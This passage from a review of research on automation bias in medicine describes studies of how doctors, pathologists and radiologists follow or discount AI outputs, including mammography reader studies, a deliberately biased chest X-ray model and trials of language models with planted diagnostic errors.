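Some of the discounting may have been reasonable. The tool used the patient's medical history, and the doctors had just read some of that history in the description. The AI result therefore overlapped with what they already knew, so they had reason to adjust their assessments less than the simple calculation suggests. But these doctors made no allowance for the overlap even when the researchers pointed it out, so it seems unlikely that many had worked it out for themselves.

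A doctor might also doubt the accuracy figures for a product she has never used. When the researchers asked doctors what they had considered, those who expressed scepticism about the tool or complained that it was a black box were less likely to adopt it, while those who mentioned its accuracy or additional data were more likely to. Adoption was not clearly related to a doctor's age or the quality of her clinic's prescribing. Nobody mentioned legal liability, but Denmark rarely penalises individual doctors for errors, and American doctors might well have brought it up.

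The experiment by Huang and colleagues is good evidence that doctors gave the AI less weight than an equally accurate dipstick. It can't show how many diagnoses they got wrong as a result, because the researchers did not decide which of the invented women had an infection. It also covers only a first encounter with the tool. The researchers cite early evidence that radiologists who get feedback over time reject AI less often, but still reject it sometimes.

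### Pathologists and tumour cells

Whereas the Danish doctors saw a category, Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a number that later determined one. The pathologists had to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25%.

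The 28 participants, 25 of whom were pathologists, first estimated the percentage in 20 images on their own. Two weeks later they assessed the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

With the AI, the average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. The researchers then looked at which side of the 25% threshold each estimate was on. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, the participant switched sides to agree with it. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these, but in the other 38 the participant had been right the first time. Switching sides therefore introduced slightly more mistakes than it corrected, even though the AI made estimates more accurate on average.

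The study's main figure, an automation bias rate of about 7%, comes from those 38 cases. Rosbach and colleagues call this automation bias "in its purest form", because participants gave up a correct judgement for a wrong AI output. But the 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was on the correct side of the threshold and could not have caused this error. The rate must have been higher among cases in which the participant had been right and the AI was wrong.

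Some of the 38 switches might have happened without the AI. A pathologist who estimates 24% one week could easily estimate 27% two weeks later. Because nobody did the second round without AI, the study cannot separate this ordinary variation from the AI's influence.

The researchers also estimated how much each source contributed to the final figure. The participant's own first estimate had somewhat more weight (0.55) than the AI's (0.44). These weights have the same weakness as the 7%. When the AI is accurate, a careful second look at the image will tend to bring a pathologist closer to the AI's figure, even if she ignores the AI.

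Under time pressure from a countdown, participants gave more weight to the AI's estimate (0.48, compared with 0.41 without the countdown) and less to their own (0.50, compared with 0.57). They didn't follow the AI across the threshold any more often, with 19 harmful switches in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure (28 points, compared with 19), but this could be chance because there were so few cases and the errors varied so much. A countdown is also a somewhat artificial kind of pressure, since a busy pathologist usually has too many samples but can choose how long to spend on each.

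### Over-reliance and under-reliance in the same group

A person can make both errors without changing how much she trusts the system. Suppose a pathologist always moves halfway towards the AI:

| Her first estimate | AI's estimate | Her final estimate | True figure | Result at the 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 30% | 20% | Wrong, because she moved too far |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 30% | Wrong, because she moved too little |

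Her weight of advice is 0.5 in both rows, but she over-relies on the AI in one case and under-relies on it in the other. To avoid both errors, she would need some way to tell when the AI is right, so that she could give it more weight in those cases.

The pathologists seem to have managed this to some extent. They gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this large difference may come from the second look. Even the 0.30 weight on worse advice made some final estimates less accurate.

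Averages can also hide differences between people. If a third of doctors ignore a tool and the rest give it a weight of 0.75, the average is 0.5, which looks reasonable but describes none of them. Similarly, in the Danish results, about a third of the AI group hardly changed their assessments, while the rest tended to adjust slightly too much after a positive result and not enough after a negative one. A campaign to make doctors trust the tool more might help the doctors who make little use of it, but it could also lead the others to prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics after positive results.

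### Experience, confidence and the kind of decision

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15, and reliance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each higher band. Only two participants were in the lowest band. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, found that experts may benefit less from AI support than less experienced clinicians, although the results were mixed.

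In the pathology experiment, participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, although the evidence for this was borderline. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, but it isn't clear whether confidence led them to follow the AI or whether matching the AI's answer made them confident.

Professionals may also respond differently to advice that contradicts their first judgement, but the evidence conflicts. In Kovach and colleagues' study, lay participants guessing ages revised their guesses most when the AI contradicted them. A preprint of the review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* cites real deployments in which clinicians rejected contradictory advice and patient outcomes did not change. This difference might be because clinicians have more reason to trust their first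 judgement than people guessing ages do.

In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 420 American family and internal medicine physicians about a fictional tool called MedAssist to see whether the type of decision matters. Some physicians decided whether to refer a patient for an ADHD assessment. The others decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, which the researchers considered riskier. The researchers also varied how much information physicians received about the tool.

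Neither the type of decision nor the amount of information significantly affected the study's main outcomes, physicians' confidence in their decisions and their view of whether the tool improved care. In exploratory analyses, physicians in the prescribing group reported trusting the tool's consistency less and relying more on their own examination. These differences were about 0.2 points on five-point scales, and some could be due to chance because the researchers tested many such questions. The two scenarios also involved different treatments and conditions, as well as different levels of risk.

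Physicians who had used AI before, or knew a lot about it, were more likely to say that MedAssist had improved their confidence and the care they gave. But the survey recorded only what physicians said about an imaginary patient, and did not test whether physicians with more AI experience were better at noticing when the tool was wrong.

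## Wrong categories in medical image reading

Medical images are good material for testing whether professionals notice a wrong AI output. Researchers can choose scans with known correct answers, attach a wrong output to some of them, and count how many doctors repeat the error. Radiologists call looking at a scan "reading" it, so these experiments are known as reader studies.

### How a reader study works

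Researchers collect old scans and work out the right answer for each one. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and several years of follow-up can show that a woman was healthy. Doctors then read the scans with and without the AI software, usually several weeks apart so that they forget the images. Dang, Chazard and colleagues (2022) used this design in *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, with 12 radiologists, 314 mammograms and four weeks between the two sessions.

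An ordinary sample of mammograms contains too few cancers for researchers to study how doctors miss them. The Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* found breast cancer in 0.8% of 249,402 screening examinations, so a random set of 60 would probably contain none. Researchers therefore add cancer cases. They also need many wrong AI outputs, so they select cases that real software got wrong or make up the outputs themselves.

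The best way to measure the effect of a wrong output is to compare readings of the same image with and without it. Some studies instead compare readings of images that came with right outputs and readings of other images that came with wrong ones. This comparison is weaker because the second group of images may be harder to read. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), an experiment with chest X-rays, acknowledges this problem, since every participant got wrong advice on the same X-rays. Researchers can avoid it by giving some readers a right output for an image and others a wrong output for the same image.

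### Wrong grades on mammograms

Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. These are its main categories:

| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing to report | Routine screening |
| 2 | A harmless finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably harmless, with at most a 2% chance of cancer | Another scan in about six months |
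| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy |
| 5 | Very likely cancer | Biopsy |

Reading a BI-RADS category 2 mammogram as a 4 can send a woman for a biopsy she doesn't need, while confusing categories 1 and 2 makes no difference to her care.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from a simulated system that the radiologists believed was a new AI system. To establish its credibility, it suggested the right category for all of the first 10 mammograms. It then suggested a wrong category for 12 of the other 40.

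| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that Dratsch was surprised to see the AI's suggestions affect even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggested category that was too high. In a clinic, this commission error could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

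The fall from 80% to 20% may overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because right suggestions may have helped radiologists reach 80%. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 40. The figures don't include unaided reading, so they can't separate the two effects.

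The inexperienced radiologists also under-relied on the system, since they chose a wrong category for about 20% of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion. If the percentages in the table hold across the 40 test mammograms, these radiologists graded about 62% correctly, less than the 70% they would have scored by copying every suggestion. The very experienced group scored about 71%.

### Cancers the software missed

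In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists got a suggested grade for each mammogram. Screening software may instead mark only the areas it classifies as suspicious, so a cancer it misses has no mark. A radiologist who then overlooks the cancer makes an omission error.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial system, which marked every region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong:

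| | Software marked it correctly or falsely | Software left it unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 26 | 14 |
| No cancer | 14 | 6 |

On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (10 cancers) to 39% with it (five or six). Readers had found most of these cancers six weeks earlier, so the loss fits the definition of over-reliance.

Readers did not make more commission errors. On the 14 healthy women with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers sent fewer of them for unnecessary further tests. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked a false finding on it without AI, but only two did so with AI, possibly because the low scores reassured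 them.

False marks are also easier to check than missing ones. A reader can look at the marked spot and judge it, but has to search the whole image to check an unmarked mammogram.

Another possible explanation is that readers became less willing to call women back in general. They would then miss more cancers and also clear more healthy women, which is the pattern that Taib and colleagues found. The session with AI always came second, so the change might partly reflect the repeat reading. A general reluctance would also make readers miss more of the 26 cancers that the software marked.

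Eye tracking showed that when readers missed a cancer, their eyes came to rest on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one point over a 25-second reading. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers missed the lesions because they searched less. But the difference seems too small to explain the loss of four or five cancers, and readers may have looked at some of them and judged them harmless.

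Jessie Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, and found that the radiologists were more accurate with AI (RSNA, 2025). They also looked at lesions for longer, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered less of the breast, 9.5% instead of 11.1% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). A narrower search can be useful if the software is usually right, but it leaves less attention for a cancer outside the marked areas.

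#### Do false marks mislead less experienced readers?

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that false AI results influence readers. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. The table shows how often they called a scan unremarkable when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm on it.

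| Readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Experience could therefore explain why false marks did not mislead the NHS readers, but wrong suggestions did mislead the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. One possible reason is that those radiologists were shown a BI-RADS grade, which is a conclusion, rather than a mark showing where to look. The experiments differed in many other ways, so they can't show whether the form of the output explains the different results.

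### A deliberately biased chest X-ray model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a model that was wrong about a particular group of patients. Their randomised trial, published in *JAMA* in December 2023, involved 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in the United States. According to The Hospitalist, each participant read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep up with the body's needs. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were present.

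Participants saw the first two cases without AI. For the next six, a model scored each of the three diagnoses from 0 to 100. Three of those six cases used a standard model, and the other three used a model that the researchers had biased on one diagnosis. The trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, describes three versions of the bias. One always gave pneumonia a high score if the patient was 80 or older. Another gave heart failure a high score if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and the last gave COPD a high score if the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray. Each participant saw only one version, and nobody knew which cases used a biased model.

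About half of the participants also saw a heatmap as an explanation whenever a score was above 50. The heatmap was a coloured overlay on the X-ray that showed which areas had most affected the score. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes one from the biased pneumonia model. This heatmap highlights features related to age, such as bone density, instead of the lungs, where pneumonia would be.

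Participants made 73% of their judgements correctly without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives these figures for the cases with AI:

| Model | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Heatmaps did little to protect participants from the biased model. Accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected participants to notice that the model was relying on irrelevant areas. Many may not have known what to look for, since two-thirds were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

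Without heatmaps, the loss came mainly from lower specificity. Participants diagnosed patients with conditions they did not have, which is a commission error. The average loss of 11.3 points understates the biased score's effect because it includes two diagnoses on which the model was not biased. If the whole loss came from the biased diagnosis, accuracy on that diagnosis fell by about 34 points.

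The trial can also give a rough idea of how often a model could be biased before clinicians would do better without it. Let q be the share of patients for whom its output is biased. Without heatmaps, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3, so the two effects cancel out when:

2.9 × (1 − q) = 11.3 × q

This gives a q of about 20%. If the model were biased for one patient in ten, it would still improve average accuracy by about 1.5 points. But if those patients were all over 80, the entire loss in accuracy would fall on older patients, and younger patients would get the benefit.

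This trial has three advantages over the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. It had many more participants, and it measured their unaided accuracy. The researchers also randomised which cases participants saw, so the biased outputs are less likely to have fallen on harder cases by chance. However, the participants were not radiologists, and specialists who read chest X-rays every day might have made better use of the heatmaps.

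### How far the results carry

In these experiments, the software was wrong far more often than it would be in most clinics. It was wrong on 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' 40 test mammograms and 47% of Taib and colleagues' cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 NHS mammograms and found a specificity of 94.3%, which means the system raised a false alarm for about 6 in 100 women without cancer.

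A lower AI error rate would reduce the total harm. If inexperienced radiologists responded to each suggestion as they did in the experiment, but only 5% of suggestions were wrong, they would grade about 77% of mammograms correctly instead of 62%. However, they might put more trust in a system that is nearly always right, which would make them more likely to accept each wrong suggestion.

Missed cancers are a partial exception, because they are rare among all women screened but common among women with cancer. In the NHS study, which followed women for 39 months, the Google system missed about 46% of the cancers and the first human reader missed about 56%. Some of the missed cancers were probably not yet visible. Lunit missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%) in Taib and colleagues' test, so its miss rate there was not obviously unrealistic. The false marks were much less typical, since 14 of the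 20 healthy women had them.

Readers also know they are taking a test. Without AI, the median reader in Taib and colleagues' study would have called back 11 of the 14 healthy women with false marks. In the Danish screening programme, radiologists called back fewer than 3% of all women. The 14 mammograms were unusually difficult, but readers who expect to find many cancers are also likely to be more suspicious.

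None of these experiments put patients at risk. Doctors might be more careful when a mistake could kill someone, but in a real clinic they would also face the time pressure that AHRQ links to automation bias. Familiarity with AI could also increase that bias. The NHS readers had little experience with AI, and Hall quotes radiologist Paola Clauser warning that even experienced radiologists who are used to a system performing well may not notice if it gets worse after a software update.

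The mammography and aneurysm experiments were also small, with ten readers in one and nine in the other, so a few unusual readers could noticeably change the results. The experiments are good evidence that wrong outputs can mislead doctors, including experienced ones, but they don't reliably estimate how often this happens in practice.

Some of the effect may have little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either a supposed AI system or a supposed human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital that replaced the software with a colleague's opinion could therefore have much the same problem when the colleague was wrong.

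AI can still help overall even if readers over-rely on it when it misses cancers, and randomised screening trials with real patients have found an overall benefit. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the software marks 80 of the tumours. A reader who finds 71% of cancers without AI would find 57 of those 80 and 14 of the other 20, or 71 in total. If she finds 90% of the marked cancers with AI but only 39% of the unmarked ones, as in Taib and colleagues' study, she would find 72 and 8, or 80 in total. With the software, she would find nine more cancers overall but miss six unmarked ones that she could have found without it.

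## Wrong diagnoses suggested by language models

A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot. A language model such as ChatGPT can instead suggest a diagnosis and write a paragraph justifying it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes such explanations as a key strength because they can help physicians understand and verify the diagnosis. Explanations can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

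### Why a written diagnosis is hard to check

Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A chatbot suggests a blood clot in the lung because her symptoms began suddenly, her heart is beating fast and she has just taken a long flight. The doctor can quickly confirm all three facts. But each fact supports the diagnosis only if it is more common in patients with a clot than in patients with the other diseases she might have. If 60% of patients with clots and 60% of patients with pneumonia have a fast heartbeat, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a fast heartbeat doesn't help the doctor distinguish between the two.

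The doctor also has to look for findings that the chatbot left out, such as a fever, and consider what else could explain them. By then she has done most of the work of reaching a diagnosis herself. A doctor short of time may well stop after confirming the facts the chatbot listed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites research in which people deferred to automated output more when it was harder to verify.

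A tested system's flag has a known sensitivity and specificity, which a doctor can use to revise her estimate of how likely a disease is, but she is unlikely to know how often a chatbot suggests a lung clot in patients with and without one. The chatbot's answer also depends on what she types. If she never asked the patient about a fever, the chatbot can't take it into account and may make the same mistake she does. Its agreement is then little evidence that she is right.

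### What access to a language model does on average

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial, run in late 2023, of GPT-4 as a diagnostic aid for physicians. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4. The trial gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The others had only the usual resources.

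Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The physicians would have scored far higher by copying GPT-4's best answers, which suggests under-reliance, but many of them may never have seen those answers. The researchers had carefully developed the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own, and five of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had never used the chatbot before. The scoring may also have favoured the model because it gave points for listing evidence for and against three diagnoses. GPT-4 can do this in seconds, while a physician with about ten minutes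 per case might cut it short.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The odds of a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0. The estimate for the model alone was also uncertain, because it came from three runs through the six cases. The model's lead over the physicians without GPT-4 could plausibly have been from 2 to 30 points.

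Sánchez concludes from this trial alone that AI has not improved open-ended diagnosis. Later trials are more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In the other, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether they received the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

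*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a GPT-4o tool that listens to a consultation and keeps an updated list of possible diagnoses on the doctor's screen. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per patient, and these included the right one about 75% of the time with the tool and 62% without it. Their first choice was right 57% of the time with the tool and 48% without it, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

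These doctors could not look anything up, with or without the tool, so the comparison probably overstates the tool's benefit. The company that makes the tool is one of the listed affiliations. The largest gain, 44 points, was in the hardest quarter of cases, and in the easiest quarter the doctors did about 8 points worse with the tool. However, the researchers defined a hard case as one that doctors without the tool often got wrong. A case those doctors missed through bad luck would therefore count as hard, and the doctors with the tool would look better by comparison.

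### Planted errors and AI-trained physicians

An average gain can hide the harm from wrong answers. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) planted errors to measure that harm.

The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians had access to the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

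Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. The cases came in random order so that physicians would not notice a pattern. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives these results:

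| | Unmodified recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, three of which contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the three flawed cases averaged about 28 points. Physicians who never consulted the recommendations could not have been misled by them, so among the 70% who did, the loss on the flawed cases would be about 40 points. This figure is rough, since some of them may have consulted ChatGPT for only a few of the cases.

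#### What the trial cannot show

Wrong recommendations still misled these physicians after twenty hours of training, but the training might have helped them. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points instead of 14, or they might have lost fewer than 14 if the course made physicians more willing to use ChatGPT. Cusacovich and colleagues cite evidence that the gains from language models may depend on AI-literacy training. A course could therefore make physicians better at using correct answers without making them much better at spotting wrong ones.

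As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, no group worked without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may be help that the misled physicians did not get. But the wrong advice probably also lowered their accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

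Errors in half of the cases would also be unusual in practice. A physician who kept finding mistakes might stop using the tool, but this trial was too short to show whether that would happen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues later ran a trial of warning signals as a possible remedy.

### Is this a bias about machines?

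Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman (who had also worked on the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues) and Taro Shimizu argued in response to the Qazi trial that its result reflects the ordinary effect of wrong information and does not demonstrate a bias about machines. They reasoned that a doctor given false information about a case will tend to do worse whether it comes from ChatGPT, a textbook or a consultant. To show a bias about machines, researchers would have to give some doctors the same errors from a human source, which the Qazi trial did not do.

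Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had already made that comparison with chest X-rays in *Do as AI say* (2021). In their study, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short description and diagnostic advice. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

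Radiologists performed about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The supposed source of the advice did not significantly affect either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong. A survey of how much doctors trust AI could therefore be a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

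Individual physicians differed a great deal:

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected the wrong advice both times | 28% | 17% |

Some of the physicians who were misled both times had fairly high accuracy overall. None of the measured characteristics, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would be misled.

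This is good support for Zwaan and her co-authors, but it isn't conclusive. Each participant saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the sources. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT existed, and doctors may not regard a chatbot that answers questions fluently the same way as an unnamed "AI system".

Other experiments suggest that the source sometimes matters. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used the same materials, physicians were more accurate when they believed that correct advice came from AI. The earlier experiment may not have found this effect because its participants had seen the "AI" make mistakes, which people are less willing to forgive in a machine than in a person. The Danish doctors who assessed urinary tract infections, by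 contrast, gave an AI result less weight than an equally accurate dipstick. Together, these results don't show the general tendency to believe machines over people that a strong version of automation bias would predict.

The dispute affects the choice of remedy. If doctors are vulnerable to any plausible suggestion, a course on the weaknesses of AI will address only part of the problem, and practice at checking suggestions from any source may help more. But the reply does not reduce the harm in the Qazi trial, and a doctor who would have believed a colleague just as readily can still over-rely on ChatGPT.

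Doctors usually review a case themselves before asking for a colleague's opinion, as Gaube et al. point out, but AI software may show its answer first. The doctor may then look mainly for findings that fit that answer.

### When physicians change their answers

Anchoring on one's own first answer is also a problem, and first answers can be wrong very often. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The physicians answered questions about the patient's risk and treatment, including how urgently the patient needed care. They then read advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers.

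The later journal article, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, reports that only 12% of physicians first answered the urgency question correctly, choosing full-dose aspirin and a referral to the emergency department. Another 62% would have sent the patient for a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have scheduled a return visit in a week. Many of the improvements after the physicians read GPT-4's advice were on this question, so they were clearly willing to change their first answers.

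The researchers randomised whether the patient in the video was a white man or a Black woman, but every physician received GPT-4's advice. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-4, since some physicians might have noticed their mistake just by looking at the question again.

#### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted how often physicians changed wrong answers to right ones and right answers to wrong ones. They built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's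 answer, and then decided whether to change their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they replaced 110 wrong answers with right ones and 23 right answers with wrong ones. They would have been even more accurate if they had always copied CORA's answer, which was right in about 87.5% of the decisions according to the study's counts.

How they responded to a disagreement depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

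| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians saw no passage that seemed to support an answer, they rarely accepted wrong answers, but they also rejected two-thirds of the right ones. When a passage did seem supportive, they accepted most of the right answers and 15 of the 23 wrong ones. Their view of the citations seems to have affected their willingness to accept any answer more than it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

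No genuine source can establish a wrong answer, but Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can look convincing because it discusses the right disease and drug, even if it lacks the specific evidence that would settle the question. A physician who checks only that the citation is relevant will miss this gap, just as confirming the facts a chatbot lists does not confirm its diagnosis.

The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign citation quality. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have judged its citations more generously. If so, the high ratings would partly result from persuasion rather than cause it.

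### Errors the doctor might have made anyway

Cusacovich and colleagues also ran their diagnostic tool in the background during the unassisted consultations, to see how often doctors make the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its suggestions. The cases were difficult, and the tool's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations, even though nobody had planted errors.

Doctors who could see the wrong suggestion gave a matching first diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who could not see it. If the doctors who saw the suggestions would have made matching errors 40% of the time anyway, about 21 of their 29 would have happened without the tool, and the tool may have caused the other eight or so. Counting all 29 as over-reliance would therefore overstate it more than threefold.

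The adjusted difference between the groups was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37. The tool may therefore have had no effect on these errors, or a large one. The overlap is unsurprising because the tool received only the patient's answers to the doctor's questions. If a doctor followed the wrong line of questioning, both diagnoses would have been based on the same misleading answers.

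This overlap also makes over-reliance hard to measure with real patients. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a study of African primary care clinics in which evaluators judged that clinicians had fully or partly adopted 67 of 115 potentially harmful recommendations, but some of those clinicians may already have been planning the same treatment. In a trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a computer analysis could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. Physicians with the chatbot may have ignored its assessments, or the assessments may have closely resembled what they would have written themselves.

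## Whether uncertain cases are made to fit the category

Suppose a patient is short of breath and slightly feverish, but their chest sounds clear. They could have pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. If the software outputs "pneumonia" and the doctor prescribes antibiotics, she may have made an unclear case fit the label in any of three ways. She might treat a slight fever she would normally ignore as a sign of infection. She might stop looking for other explanations and never think of a clot. Or she might still suspect a clot but prescribe antibiotics anyway, perhaps because she doesn't want to justify overriding the software.

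These call for different remedies. A list of other possible diagnoses could help a doctor who has stopped looking, but it is no use to one who already suspects the clot. Researchers also need different evidence to detect each one:

| What the doctor does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Reinterprets findings to match the label | Doctors who see different labels, assigned at random, describe or rate the same finding differently |
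| Stops looking for other explanations | Doctors who see a label ask fewer questions or consider fewer alternatives than doctors who don't |
| Disagrees with the label but acts on it | A doctor's own assessment and her decision conflict, and this happens more often when the label is wrong |

All three do most harm when the label is wrong, as it must be if a closed label set leaves out the patient's disease.

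### Reinterpreting the findings

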